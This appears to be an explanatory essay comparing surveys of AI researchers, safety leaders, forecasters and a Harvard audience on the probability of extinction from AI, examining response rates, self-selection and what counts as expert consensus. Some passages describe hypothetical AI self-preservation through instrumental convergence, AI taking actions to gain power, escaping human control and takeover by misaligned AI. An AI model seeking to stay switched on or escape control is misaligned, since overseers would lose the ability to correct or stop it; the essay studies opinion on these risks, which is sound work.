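Researchers who expect very capable AI were more likely to worry about extinction, although few of them put it first either. About half of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 5 percent of this group worried about "existential risk/alignment", compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. The 5 percent probably refers to existential risk alone, since 4.0 percent of all respondents separately named alignment and control. One in ten of those who disagreed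 named hype, compared with 2 percent of those who agreed.

The answers also date from the summer of 2024. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. None of the UCL team's categories covers that risk. The 20 out of 25 can't be compared with the UCL percentages, because the interviewees were a small, selected group and could name several risks, but a new survey might well need a category for a worry shared by so many prominent researchers.

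### Why the response rate is both 7.6 and 4 percent

The AI Impacts and UCL survey teams have criticised each other's methods. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace writes that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4 percent, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent. Both figures are correct because they measure responses at different stages of the survey.

| Stage of the UCL survey | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
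|---|---|---|
| Started the questionnaire | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote down a worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues calculate the UCL survey's response rate using a standard definition that gives credit for partly finished questionnaires. Grace counts only the replies they analysed, which gives 4 percent, and compares this with 15 percent for her own survey, which includes everyone who answered at least one question. Neither method gives a fair comparison. It would be better to compare the people who finished, who made up 5.3 percent of those invited to the UCL survey and 14 percent of those contacted for Grace's 2023 survey of AI authors. Grace's team left dead email addresses out of its total, but including them would lower its rate by only about one percentage point. Her survey's response rate was considerably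 higher, but the gap is smaller than the one between 15 and 4 percent.

Grace's more serious complaint is that the UCL team, unlike hers, did not report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely. Its direction is hard to guess. Researchers interested in the social side of AI may have been more willing to complete a questionnaire about values and public participation, which would have favoured worries about misinformation and jobs over worries about extinction.

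Grace also objects that the UCL team chose its population in an opaque way and excluded 20 percent of the completed questionnaires. She was writing about the team's first report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The March 2026 paper lists the categories and dates that the team used to find authors, which answers much of her first objection. It also explains that the team excluded completed questionnaires from people who had not ticked "yes" on a consent form. Requiring consent is proper, but it would be odd if 1,058 people had completed the questionnaire without agreeing to take part.

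O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL have a more fundamental objection to the 2023 survey. They think asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and leaves no room for researchers who would frame the danger differently. They write that this approach "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty", and note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

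A respondent who thinks the question makes no sense has no good way to say so in a box for a percentage. An open question lets such a person write about hype instead, and about 190 people did. The complaint that probability surveys hide the diversity of researchers' views is less convincing. The individual answers show a great deal of disagreement, though a headline that gives only the median hides it. A question about top worries hides a different kind of disagreement, because two researchers who both wrote "misinformation" may put the chance of extinction at 0 and 40 percent, and the UCL data would not distinguish them.

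The UCL survey asked what worries researchers most, while Grace's extinction questions asked for probabilities, and this difference would remain even if both surveys were flawless. Neither team's criticism is therefore a reason to prefer one result over the other as a measure of what researchers believe.

### What researchers want done

The priority people give a risk can differ from both how much they worry about it and how likely they think it is. Someone may want more work on a danger that they consider unlikely and hardly worry about, because almost nobody is working on it.

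In the 2023 survey, 70 percent of the 1,329 people asked wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did at the time, up from 49 percent in 2016 and 68 percent in 2022. This was the broadest agreement on any of the survey's questions about what the world should do about AI risk, and it was well above the 58 percent who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. But the organisers defined safety research broadly. According to the Grace and colleagues preprint, their examples included making machine learning easier for people to interpret, policy research on the public benefits of AI, and research on long-term existential risks, so a respondent could want much more safety research without wanting any on existential risks.

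The organisers also presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is a version of the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving AI systems the goals people intend. Fifty-four percent of respondents called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

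These answers can be consistent, because the value of working on a problem now depends on how much progress the work would bring as well as on the problem's importance. A researcher may think that alignment will be vital one day but that nobody can do much about it until the relevant systems exist, or that it is so hard that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. Others see the difficulty as a reason to start early. Either way, the result weakens any inference that a problem should come first because it matters enormously.

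Respondents disagreed even more about the speed of AI development. When asked which pace of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current pace and 38 percent a faster pace. Many may therefore have seen a substantial chance of disaster without wanting to slow down. Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That question was about the most advanced systems rather than AI progress as a whole, so the two results don't measure a trend.

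Two further surveys, both summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, point to the same mixture of hope and caution. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41 percent, saw both as high, and only 21 percent were simply positive. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77 percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. That shows a clear preference for caution, but the risks could be of any kind, so members could hold that preference without having considered extinction.

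## How the answer changes with the experts asked and the year

The 5 percent median comes from people who had published at large AI venues and answered in October 2023. Other organisers have asked similar questions of people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and the audience of a public lecture. These groups' median answers range from 0.38 percent to about 50 percent.

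Much of this range comes from differences in who answered and what they had to estimate. In the table, superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and the Delphi panel is the 272 experts whom Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted.

| Group and date | Event | Horizon | Respondents | How they came to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, October 2023, general question | Extinction-level outcome from AI | None | 1,321 | Published at six AI venues; 15% of those contacted replied | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
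| AI authors, October 2023, 100-year question | The same | 100 years | 655 | The same | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Up to 32 | Organisers recruited them | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | 2100 | Up to 89 | Strong record in earlier contests | Median 0.38% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 59 | Attended a summit on existential risk | Median 25%, mean 34% |
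| Audience at a Harvard talk, March 2026 | Extinction-level outcome if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | 89 | Chose to attend | Median between 40% and 60% |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for each of 24 risks | 2025–2030 | 272 | Experts who joined the study | Above 10% for 18 of the risks |

Only two comparisons in the table are direct. The two groups of AI authors came from the same population and got nearly the same question, and the two groups in the tournament forecast the same event. The tournament figures are for literal extinction, so they should be lower than the AI authors' figures even if everyone held the same views. The safety leaders' question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered plague would also count.

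The Delphi row is not comparable with the others because its threshold for catastrophe is much lower. A series of cyberattacks could meet it by costing $100 billion, without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues report a probability above 10 percent for each of 18 risks within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be more than 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. They are surely not independent, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of how much lower the threshold is.

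Even the population of "AI authors" depends on which venues the organisers choose. Margaret Mitchell, the ethics scientist who ignored the 2023 invitation, pointed out to Scientific American that they had left out AI ethics conferences such as FAccT and AIES. Researchers there may well be less worried about extinction. But suppose the organisers had added a thousand of them to the 18,459 people they could reach, the added researchers had replied at the same rate as everyone else, and everyone who replied from that group had put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5 percent. The share of all respondents putting it at 5 percent or more would have dropped only from 57.8 to 54.8 percent.

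### People who work on the danger

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median AI author's.

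The 100-year question from 2023 is the closest match to the leaders' question. The leaders' median is five times as high, although it covers a period about a quarter shorter. Their estimate also includes causes other than AI, which must raise it somewhat, but probably not by much because the group's main concern is AI.

The leaders also disagree with one another at least as much as AI authors do. The middle half of their answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and nine of the 59 leaders answered 70 percent or more. The standard deviation of the leaders' answers was 24 points, compared with 23 for AI authors' answers to the general question in 2023.

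Some of that disagreement is about the word "disempowerment". One respondent put extinction itself below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of human no longer existed. The 25 percent is therefore an even worse guide to literal extinction than the AI authors' 5 percent.

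The leaders expect powerful AI sooner than the AI authors do, but this may not fully explain why they are more worried. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI, which the organisers defined as the ability to automate more than 90 percent of the jobs of 2025, was 2033. The AI authors' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence, a somewhat more demanding standard, was 2047. Among the leaders, however, the correlation between AGI dates and risk estimates was only −0.25, so a straight-line relationship with the dates would account for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. Two leaders who expect AGI in the same year can easily differ by 40 percentage points in their risk estimates.

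A better explanation is that people join this field because they think the risk is high. Somebody who finds the arguments weak goes back to other work, so their lower estimate is missing from the summit's median four years later. One critic of the results thought the organisers had selected heavily for agreement with a particular cluster of views, covering perhaps 30 percent of the thinking about existential risk. The organisers' side accepted that an event on this subject selects for such views, but doubted that the reading material sent to attendees had influenced them as much as the critic suggested.

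The leaders may still be right, and they should not be dismissed for specialising in the question, since they have spent more time on it than almost anyone else. But their estimates alone don't show whether studying AI risk convinced them or whether they chose to study it because they were already worried. The same difficulty arises with philosophers of religion, who are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. The summit survey is good evidence of what prominent people in AI safety believe, but it would be a mistake to present their 25 percent as the view of AI researchers.

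A high estimate did not determine the leaders' priorities either. They leaned very slightly towards spending less of the field's effort on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, almost entirely because of those who expected AGI after 2032. Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more effort on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

### Forecasters and a standing panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters. Over several months, the participants estimated the chances of various catastrophes, shared their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Karger and colleagues reported the results along with those of the experiment on rare events.

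The AI specialists gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. The specialists' estimate was about eight times as high, and months of argument did little to close the gap. Their 3 percent is not far from the AI authors' 5 percent, given that the tournament question left out disempowerment.

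Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of individual estimates from domain experts and superforecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

The superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that events settle within a year or two, where expecting no dramatic change is usually a good policy. That habit might serve them well in estimating extinction risk from AI, or it might be wrong for a technology unlike any before it. As with the imagined forecaster who never goes below 1 percent, a good record on ordinary questions is not enough to show that their estimates of this risk are right.

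The same institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer forecasting questions repeatedly over several years. The panel could be very useful for detecting changes of mind, because the same people answer each time. One of its prominent early results concerned the speed of AI progress, and the institute at first presented it as a 23 percent probability of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. Panellists had actually predicted the share of the panel that would later say this scenario fitted best. A critic noticed the difference, and the institute corrected its report. Neither version estimates the probability of extinction, and someone could expect very rapid progress while thinking extinction unlikely.

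### An audience at Harvard

Self-selection can change the answer a lot even when the question stays almost the same. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a conversation that included counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after the event.

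About 180 people came, and 89 completed both questionnaires. Before the talk began, their median answer was in the band from 40 to 60 percent, and 57 percent of them put the risk at 40 percent or more. By contrast, at most a quarter of AI authors can have answered that high on the general question in 2023, because their upper quartile was no more than 24 percent. Suppose that a quarter of the people who heard about the talk held such a view. To make up 57 percent of the audience, they would have to have been

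$$\frac{0.57 / 0.43}{0.25 / 0.75} \approx 4$$

times as likely as everyone else to come and answer. For an evening lecture with that title, this does not seem much.

Selection probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Kestin and Soares told attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out the laws or treaties that might prevent a disaster. They also asked attendees to choose one of seven bands instead of writing a number. The middle band was labeled "roughly a coin flip", which would appeal to someone with no idea. The event also took place more than two years after the AI authors answered, and AI had become much more capable in that time.

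Only eight of the 89 people were faculty or academic researchers, so the result is weak evidence about experts. But the same self-selection occurs wherever people choose whether to take part, including at a summit on existential risk and, more weakly, in surveys that researchers are invited to answer.

The study's participants also rated the extinction statement, and 93 percent agreed with it before the talk. Only 57 percent put the risk at 40 percent or more, so even in this very worried audience, at least 36 percent (93 − 57) agreed with the statement while giving a lower probability.

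### Does knowledge make researchers worry?

Severin Field tried to find the beliefs behind such differences among experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 77 percent (78 percent in the abstract) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated".

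The two percentages add up to 120, so at least 20 percent of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, since a researcher who puts the risk at 3 percent may think colleagues should take it seriously and also be irritated by talk of near-certain doom.

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think the risks are overstated and humans can always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they were more likely to want researchers to be concerned. Much of the disagreement about probabilities may therefore be about what kind of thing an advanced AI will be. Someone who is sure that humans can switch off a misbehaving system has little reason to give an estimate above 1 percent.

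The respondents least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned. Most respondents knew little about these ideas. For example, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, because those means help with almost any goal.

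One explanation is that researchers become more concerned as they learn more. A researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence may assume that a machine would act to preserve itself only if someone programmed it to, and may worry more after learning why that isn't necessarily true. Field favours something like this explanation and recommends explaining the basic concepts better.

The other explanation is that people who are already concerned seek out the knowledge. The terms in the questionnaire come from the writing of people who take the danger seriously, and few others have a reason to learn them. A sceptic might also have heard the arguments in plain language and rejected them without ever learning the terms.

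The Harvard study gives some support to the first explanation. Among 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates after the talk and none lowered them. Their average rose by about 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. So arguments can raise newcomers' estimates, at least for an evening and in a room where they may feel some pressure to agree. Yet Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and estimates before the talk, though we would expect one if knowledge reliably produced worry. Self-selection may have hidden such a link, since newcomers who found the idea silly had little reason to come.

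Field's sample is too small to separate the explanations, mainly because it includes so few safety researchers. They make up 9.3 percent of respondents, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme with which Field is affiliated. The published occupation percentages fit 86 people better than 111, which would mean there were eight safety researchers. Their average score on each of the nine statements is a multiple of one-seventh, so those averages probably come from only seven people.

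Including safety researchers in the sample hardly affects the headline result. If eight of them all agreed that their colleagues should be concerned, leaving them out would lower the share who agreed from 77 percent to about 75. Including them could affect the link between familiarity and concern much more, because a handful of very worried people who know all the terms can strengthen a correlation in a small sample. Finding out whether familiarity or concern comes first would require following the same researchers for several years and recording when they learned the arguments and when, if ever, their estimates changed.

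### Newer extinction estimates

All the AI authors' estimates date from 2023 or earlier, because the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey have been slow to appear. AlexChalk (2025) asked for something newer in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon".

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the estimates of 241 models with those of human experts, still using the 1,321 answers from October 2023 as the human benchmark. The models' median was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower spread than among people. But developers train the models on much the same text, so their estimates are far from independent, and their agreement is no evidence that researchers have converged.

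Fast progress is a reason to expect AI researchers to give higher figures today. But their median risk estimate stayed at 5 percent between 2022 and 2023, even though AI Impacts found that the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question. Three more years have passed since then, so the 5 percent figure doesn't measure current opinion.

### Faster or slower

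There is newer evidence on a related question, whether AI development should slow down. In 2023, 35 percent of AI authors chose slower progress, 38 percent faster progress and 27 percent the current speed. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, a majority favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A rise from 35 percent to a majority in three years would be a large change in opinion.

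The two figures do not establish that it happened, partly because the 2023 question was about hopes and covered all kinds of AI. A researcher who builds medical imaging software may want her own field to speed up and the few companies building the most advanced AI to slow down.

The people may differ as well as the question. If both surveys had used the same wording and opinion had stayed at 35 percent, those in favour of slowing would need to be

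$$\frac{0.50 / 0.50}{0.35 / 0.65} \approx 1.9$$

times as likely as others to end up in the new sample for it to show an even split. A survey that recruits through safety organisations could easily do that. One that writes to every author at the large conferences probably would not. The headline figure of "more than half" does not reveal which kind of survey this was, so it is too early to credit the difference to either a new mood or a new sample.

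Respondents' answers can also change while their preferences stay the same. Those who chose "the current speed" in 2023 meant the speed of AI progress at that time. If AI now advances faster, someone who still wants the 2023 pace has to ask for a slowdown. In 2023, 62 percent wanted that pace or a slower one.

The University College London team asked a different question in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew, four in ten respondents rejected the idea of developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29 percent supported it. People who are happy with the present pace can reject maximum speed without wanting a slowdown, so this result cannot be treated as a point on a trend from 35 percent in 2023 to more than half in 2026.

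The employees' letter of July 2026 asked for tools to pace AI development, but it does not show that insiders already want to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that society "may need the option to buy time", and a person can want that option without wanting a slowdown now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, which is close to the Center for AI Safety's purpose in 2023.

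To measure a change in opinion, organisers would have to repeat the 2023 question word for word with authors from the same six venues. They would also need to ask what speed respondents mean by "current".

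## Testing what the statement implies against the survey figures

People often cite the extinction statement and the 2023 survey of AI authors together, as if each confirmed the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites both to support its claim of a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its evidence includes the statement's hundreds of signatures, warnings from Yoshua Bengio and several company heads, and the 38 percent of survey respondents who saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The other 62 percent saw a smaller chance, so the figure looks more like evidence against a consensus. Whether the claim is wrong depends on which of at least four things the experts supposedly agree about.

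| What "experts agree" could mean | A survey would confirm it if | A survey would refute it if |
|---|---|---|
| Many experts take the risk seriously | A large number of researchers gave a substantial probability | Nearly everyone answered zero or close to it |
| Most AI researchers think the risk is more than negligible | Over half gave a probability above the negligible range | Over half gave one within that range |
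| Most would rank the risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority | Over half of a representative sample endorsed that ranking | Over half rejected it |
| Experts roughly agree how probable extinction is | Most answers were close together | Answers varied widely |

Experts can agree closely on the probability of extinction and still consider the risk negligible, as most would if every researcher put it at one in a million.

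### More than a thousand researchers

A head count is enough to show that many experts take the risk seriously. The roughly 310 AI scientists on the Center for AI Safety's list go some way towards this, and the survey adds a larger number. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, 38 percent gave at least 10 percent:

$$0.38 \times 2{,}704 \approx 1{,}030 \text{ people}.$$

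Non-response bias can't undo this result, because these thousand or so published researchers gave their answers whatever their silent colleagues think.

Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Fifty-five percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and 17 percent chose "not much" or "hardly at all". These answers don't necessarily show that researchers themselves dismiss the danger, because the question doesn't specify whose concerns it means. A researcher may think the public got its fears from films and still have fears of their own. Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a low opinion of what the general public understands.

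Both the signatures and the survey support the claim that many experts take the risk seriously. The claim is true but weak, because a thousand experts would count as "many" and yet make up less than 6 percent of the researchers the survey's organisers could reach. It would still hold if nearly all the others saw no danger.

### Where "negligible" ends

Whether most AI researchers think the risk is more than negligible depends on which probabilities count as negligible. Let $t$ be the smallest probability that someone would consider more than negligible, and let $S(t)$ be the share of respondents who gave an estimate of at least $t$. By that person's standard, most respondents think the risk is more than negligible when $S(t)$ is above one half.

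Non-response matters here, because the claim is about a share of the field. The earlier formula for bias gives the true share when people who hold a view are $k$ times as likely to reply as people who don't. Setting the true share to one half gives the ratio at which a field would be evenly split, although a share $s$ of the respondents hold the view:

$$\frac{s}{s + k(1-s)} = \frac{1}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

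If $k$ is above 1, most respondents held the view, and so does most of the field unless worried researchers were at least $k$ times as likely to reply as the rest. If $k$ is below 1, most of the field could hold the view only if worried researchers were less likely to reply than the rest.

| Smallest probability that counts as more than negligible | Share of respondents who gave at least that | Ratio $k$ for an even split |
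|---|---|---|
| 1% | At least 57.8%; almost 75% in 2022 | 1.4 to nearly 3 |
| 5% | 57.8% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the question | 0.6 to 1.04 |
| 25% | About 10% on the "extremely bad" question | 0.1 |

The answer changes from yes to no as the threshold rises from 5 to 10 percent. At 10 percent, only the question about losing control of AI produced a majority, and a very slight bias in the survey would be enough to account for that majority.

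For a danger that could kill everyone, 1 percent seems a more sensible threshold than 10 percent. It is 3,000 times the chance of being killed by lightning, which is 1 in 300,000. Judging by expected deaths, a credence of about 1 percent is also enough for even a demanding person to sign the extinction statement. Most respondents are above this threshold, probably well above it.

Two other surveys, both summarised by Grace and colleagues, support the claim less strongly. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the question about long-run outcomes to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, of whom 524 took part. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, so at least half gave 2 percent or more, but no majority gave 5 percent or more. The 2023 majority at 5 percent was therefore absent in 2019, while a majority gave at least 1 percent in both years.

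The other survey, by Michael and colleagues, went to researchers in computational linguistics in 2022. Of those who responded, 36 percent agreed it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. "Plausible" is as vague as "negligible", and a researcher who puts the chance at 3 percent might reasonably deny both that a catastrophe is plausible and that the risk is negligible. Still, the result suggests that a majority can disappear when the question uses a word instead of a number.

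### Ninety-five percent agreement

Even a solid majority is well short of what scientists usually call a consensus. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, argues on the OUPblog that a claim is an established fact when more than 95 percent of a large, diverse and international scientific community accepts it as a result of scientific work. He thinks no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. The abstract of *What is future-proof science?* requires more than acceptance, since at least 95 percent of the scientists would have to call the claim a "scientific fact".

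Such agreement proved hard to measure. For *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to ask whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2 percent agreed. That is below the 95 percent standard, even though hardly any claim in medicine is more secure.

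The team suggests several reasons. Some people may have clicked "neutral" to avoid answering, some believe that nothing in science is beyond doubt, and some enjoy being contrary. The wording probably mattered too. At Argentina's national research council, only 78 percent agreed. About six months later, the team asked scientists there whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, leaving out "beyond reasonable doubt". Of the 143 who replied, more than 99 percent agreed.

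Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline instead of a fixed cut-off. If a settled fact gets about 93 percent agreement with their method, then another claim that scores about the same has solid support. For comparison, they cite studies that found 97 percent or more agreement on human-caused global warming, some by surveying scientists and others by counting the conclusions of published papers.

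No survey result on catastrophic risk from AI comes near either figure. The 58 percent who put the risk at 5 percent or more are far below both, as are the 77 percent in Field's survey who thought technical researchers should be concerned. Even the claim that the risk is above zero might not have enough support to reach either figure, since a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave extremely bad outcomes no chance. Some of them may have rounded down from a tiny fraction of a percent.

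This alone does not show that AI researchers are less united than climate scientists, though. The climate and COVID surveys asked whether respondents accepted a proposition, so the share who did measures agreement directly. The 2023 survey asked for credences, which form the curve $S(t)$, and reducing that curve to a single percentage requires choosing a threshold.

Suppose every AI researcher agreed that the probability of human extinction from AI was exactly 5 percent. They would all say no if asked whether AI *will* cause extinction, and yes if asked whether it *might*. A yes-or-no poll can also hide differences in confidence. Two climate scientists may both accept that humans are warming the planet, though one is 90 percent sure and the other 99.9 percent. Asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction is more like asking those scientists how much warming a doubling of carbon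 dioxide would cause, which they may also disagree about.

The evidence also differs. Scientists could examine the virus before they answered, but extinction from AI is a possible future event that researchers can't observe before answering. Well-informed researchers can weigh incomplete evidence differently without any of them making a mistake, so 95 percent agreement on a probability is too much to expect. It is reasonable to look for that level of agreement on the extinction statement, because the statement is a proposition rather than a probability.

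### The sentence that nobody has put to AI researchers

A majority of AI researchers may well think that AI extinction risk belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. No published survey appears to have tested this directly by asking a representative sample whether they agree with the statement.

Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement. About 40 percent of the Harvard undergraduates and 93 percent of the people who came to the Harvard talk also agreed. Agreement varies too much between these groups to guess the researchers' answer.

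The closest evidence on how AI compares with other dangers comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, its members estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert saw a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and a 15 percent chance of one from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67 percent of the total risk to AI in that scenario, and about 30 percent if progress is slow.

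Even in the slow scenario, the estimated risk from AI is roughly level with the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. The median for an AI-related catastrophe in that scenario was 2 percent. If that is 30 percent of the total, the total is about 6.7 percent and everything else accounts for 4.7. If pandemics and nuclear war split the remainder equally, each would be at about 2.3 percent. This calculation is rough because medians can't be divided exactly in this way and the panel did not report separate figures for pandemics and nuclear war.

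However, the panel's experts are not a random sample of AI researchers, and the size of a risk does not determine its priority. The categories also overlap. Some forecasters found it hard to imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve AI, so they may have counted a pandemic engineered with AI's help as an AI catastrophe.

Other evidence bears less directly on the question. Saeri and colleagues had experts rank 24 AI risks, but only against one another. In Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023), computer science professors at top US research universities agreed that AI needs regulation but disagreed about whether it will ever escape human control. They could want regulation for many reasons besides extinction. The 70 percent of AI authors who wanted society to prioritize safety research more were judging it against its current priority, not against pandemic preparedness.

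The computational linguists' answers are the strongest evidence that most researchers would reject the statement. Someone who finds an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war implausible seems unlikely to rank AI alongside nuclear war as a priority. But only about one in twenty of the survey's target population took part, all from one part of the field, and they answered in 2022, when AI was far less capable.

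Most AI researchers would probably agree with the statement today, since assigning a small probability to extinction is enough to agree with it and it contains no specific demands. It is a guess that they would agree, and also a guess that they do.

### A survey that would settle it

Vickers and colleagues' method would suit the extinction statement well because it was designed for a single sentence and takes each person about ten seconds. Recipients get a short email from a colleague at their institution and choose one of five levels of agreement. This produced a response rate of 34 percent, more than twice that of the 2023 survey of AI authors.

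The organisers would have to survey a different population. Vickers and colleagues surveyed physicists, chemists, biologists, earth scientists and health scientists, and left out anyone working in industry, partly because they rarely have public email addresses. An AI survey that left out industry would miss many of the people who build the most advanced systems. The organisers would do better to draw names at random from people who publish at large AI conferences, and to ask the leading companies to forward the email to a random sample of their research staff.

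The sample need not be large. With 385 replies, the margin of error for a share near one half is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{385}} \approx 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. At a response rate of 34 percent, that would take about 1,130 invitations.

Two thirds of the people invited would still be silent, but the order of the replies offers a clue to their views. In the COVID-19 survey, agreement was 95.2 percent among the first 4,505 people to answer and 93.2 percent among all 6,807. Among the 2,302 who answered later, it was therefore

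$$\frac{0.932 \times 6{,}807 - 0.952 \times 4{,}505}{2{,}302} \approx 89 \text{ percent}.$$

People who needed a reminder were less likely to agree with the extinction statement, and those who never replied may have been even less likely to agree. If agreement fell from 65 percent among early respondents to 45 percent among late ones, the survey would not justify reporting a majority.

The email should not mention Geoffrey Hinton or any other signer, since a famous name could sway people. The organisers could also show a random half of the respondents a version with "serious risks from AI" in place of "the risk of extinction from AI". If both versions got the same support, many people may be paying little attention to the word "extinction", as Bruce Schneier did when he signed. Finally, the organisers should ask everyone for a probability of literal extinction. Kestin and Soares asked their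 audience for both agreement and a probability, and doing the same with researchers would show how likely people who endorse the sentence think extinction is.

### No shared probability

It is much clearer that experts do not roughly agree on the probability of extinction. Answers to the 2023 survey would fail even a generous test, such as requiring the middle half to lie within a factor of three, by a wide margin. On the general question, the middle half probably ran from 1 to 20 percent, a factor of twenty.

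Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, write that "participants expressed a wide range of views on almost every question" and that some of the broadest agreement was about how open the future is. They also asked about eleven traits that AI systems might have in 2043, such as taking actions to gain power, and found nothing close to unanimity on any of them. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace points out that with predictions this varied, the experts "must each be fairly inaccurate on average".

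People who signed the extinction statement also give different probabilities. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several signers' estimates from 2023. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his above 80 percent but said it had been about 20 percent two years earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, gave 70 percent and called anyone below about 20 percent "very unreasonable". Most AI authors who answered the general question gave estimates below that level, as did Schneier, who also signed the statement.

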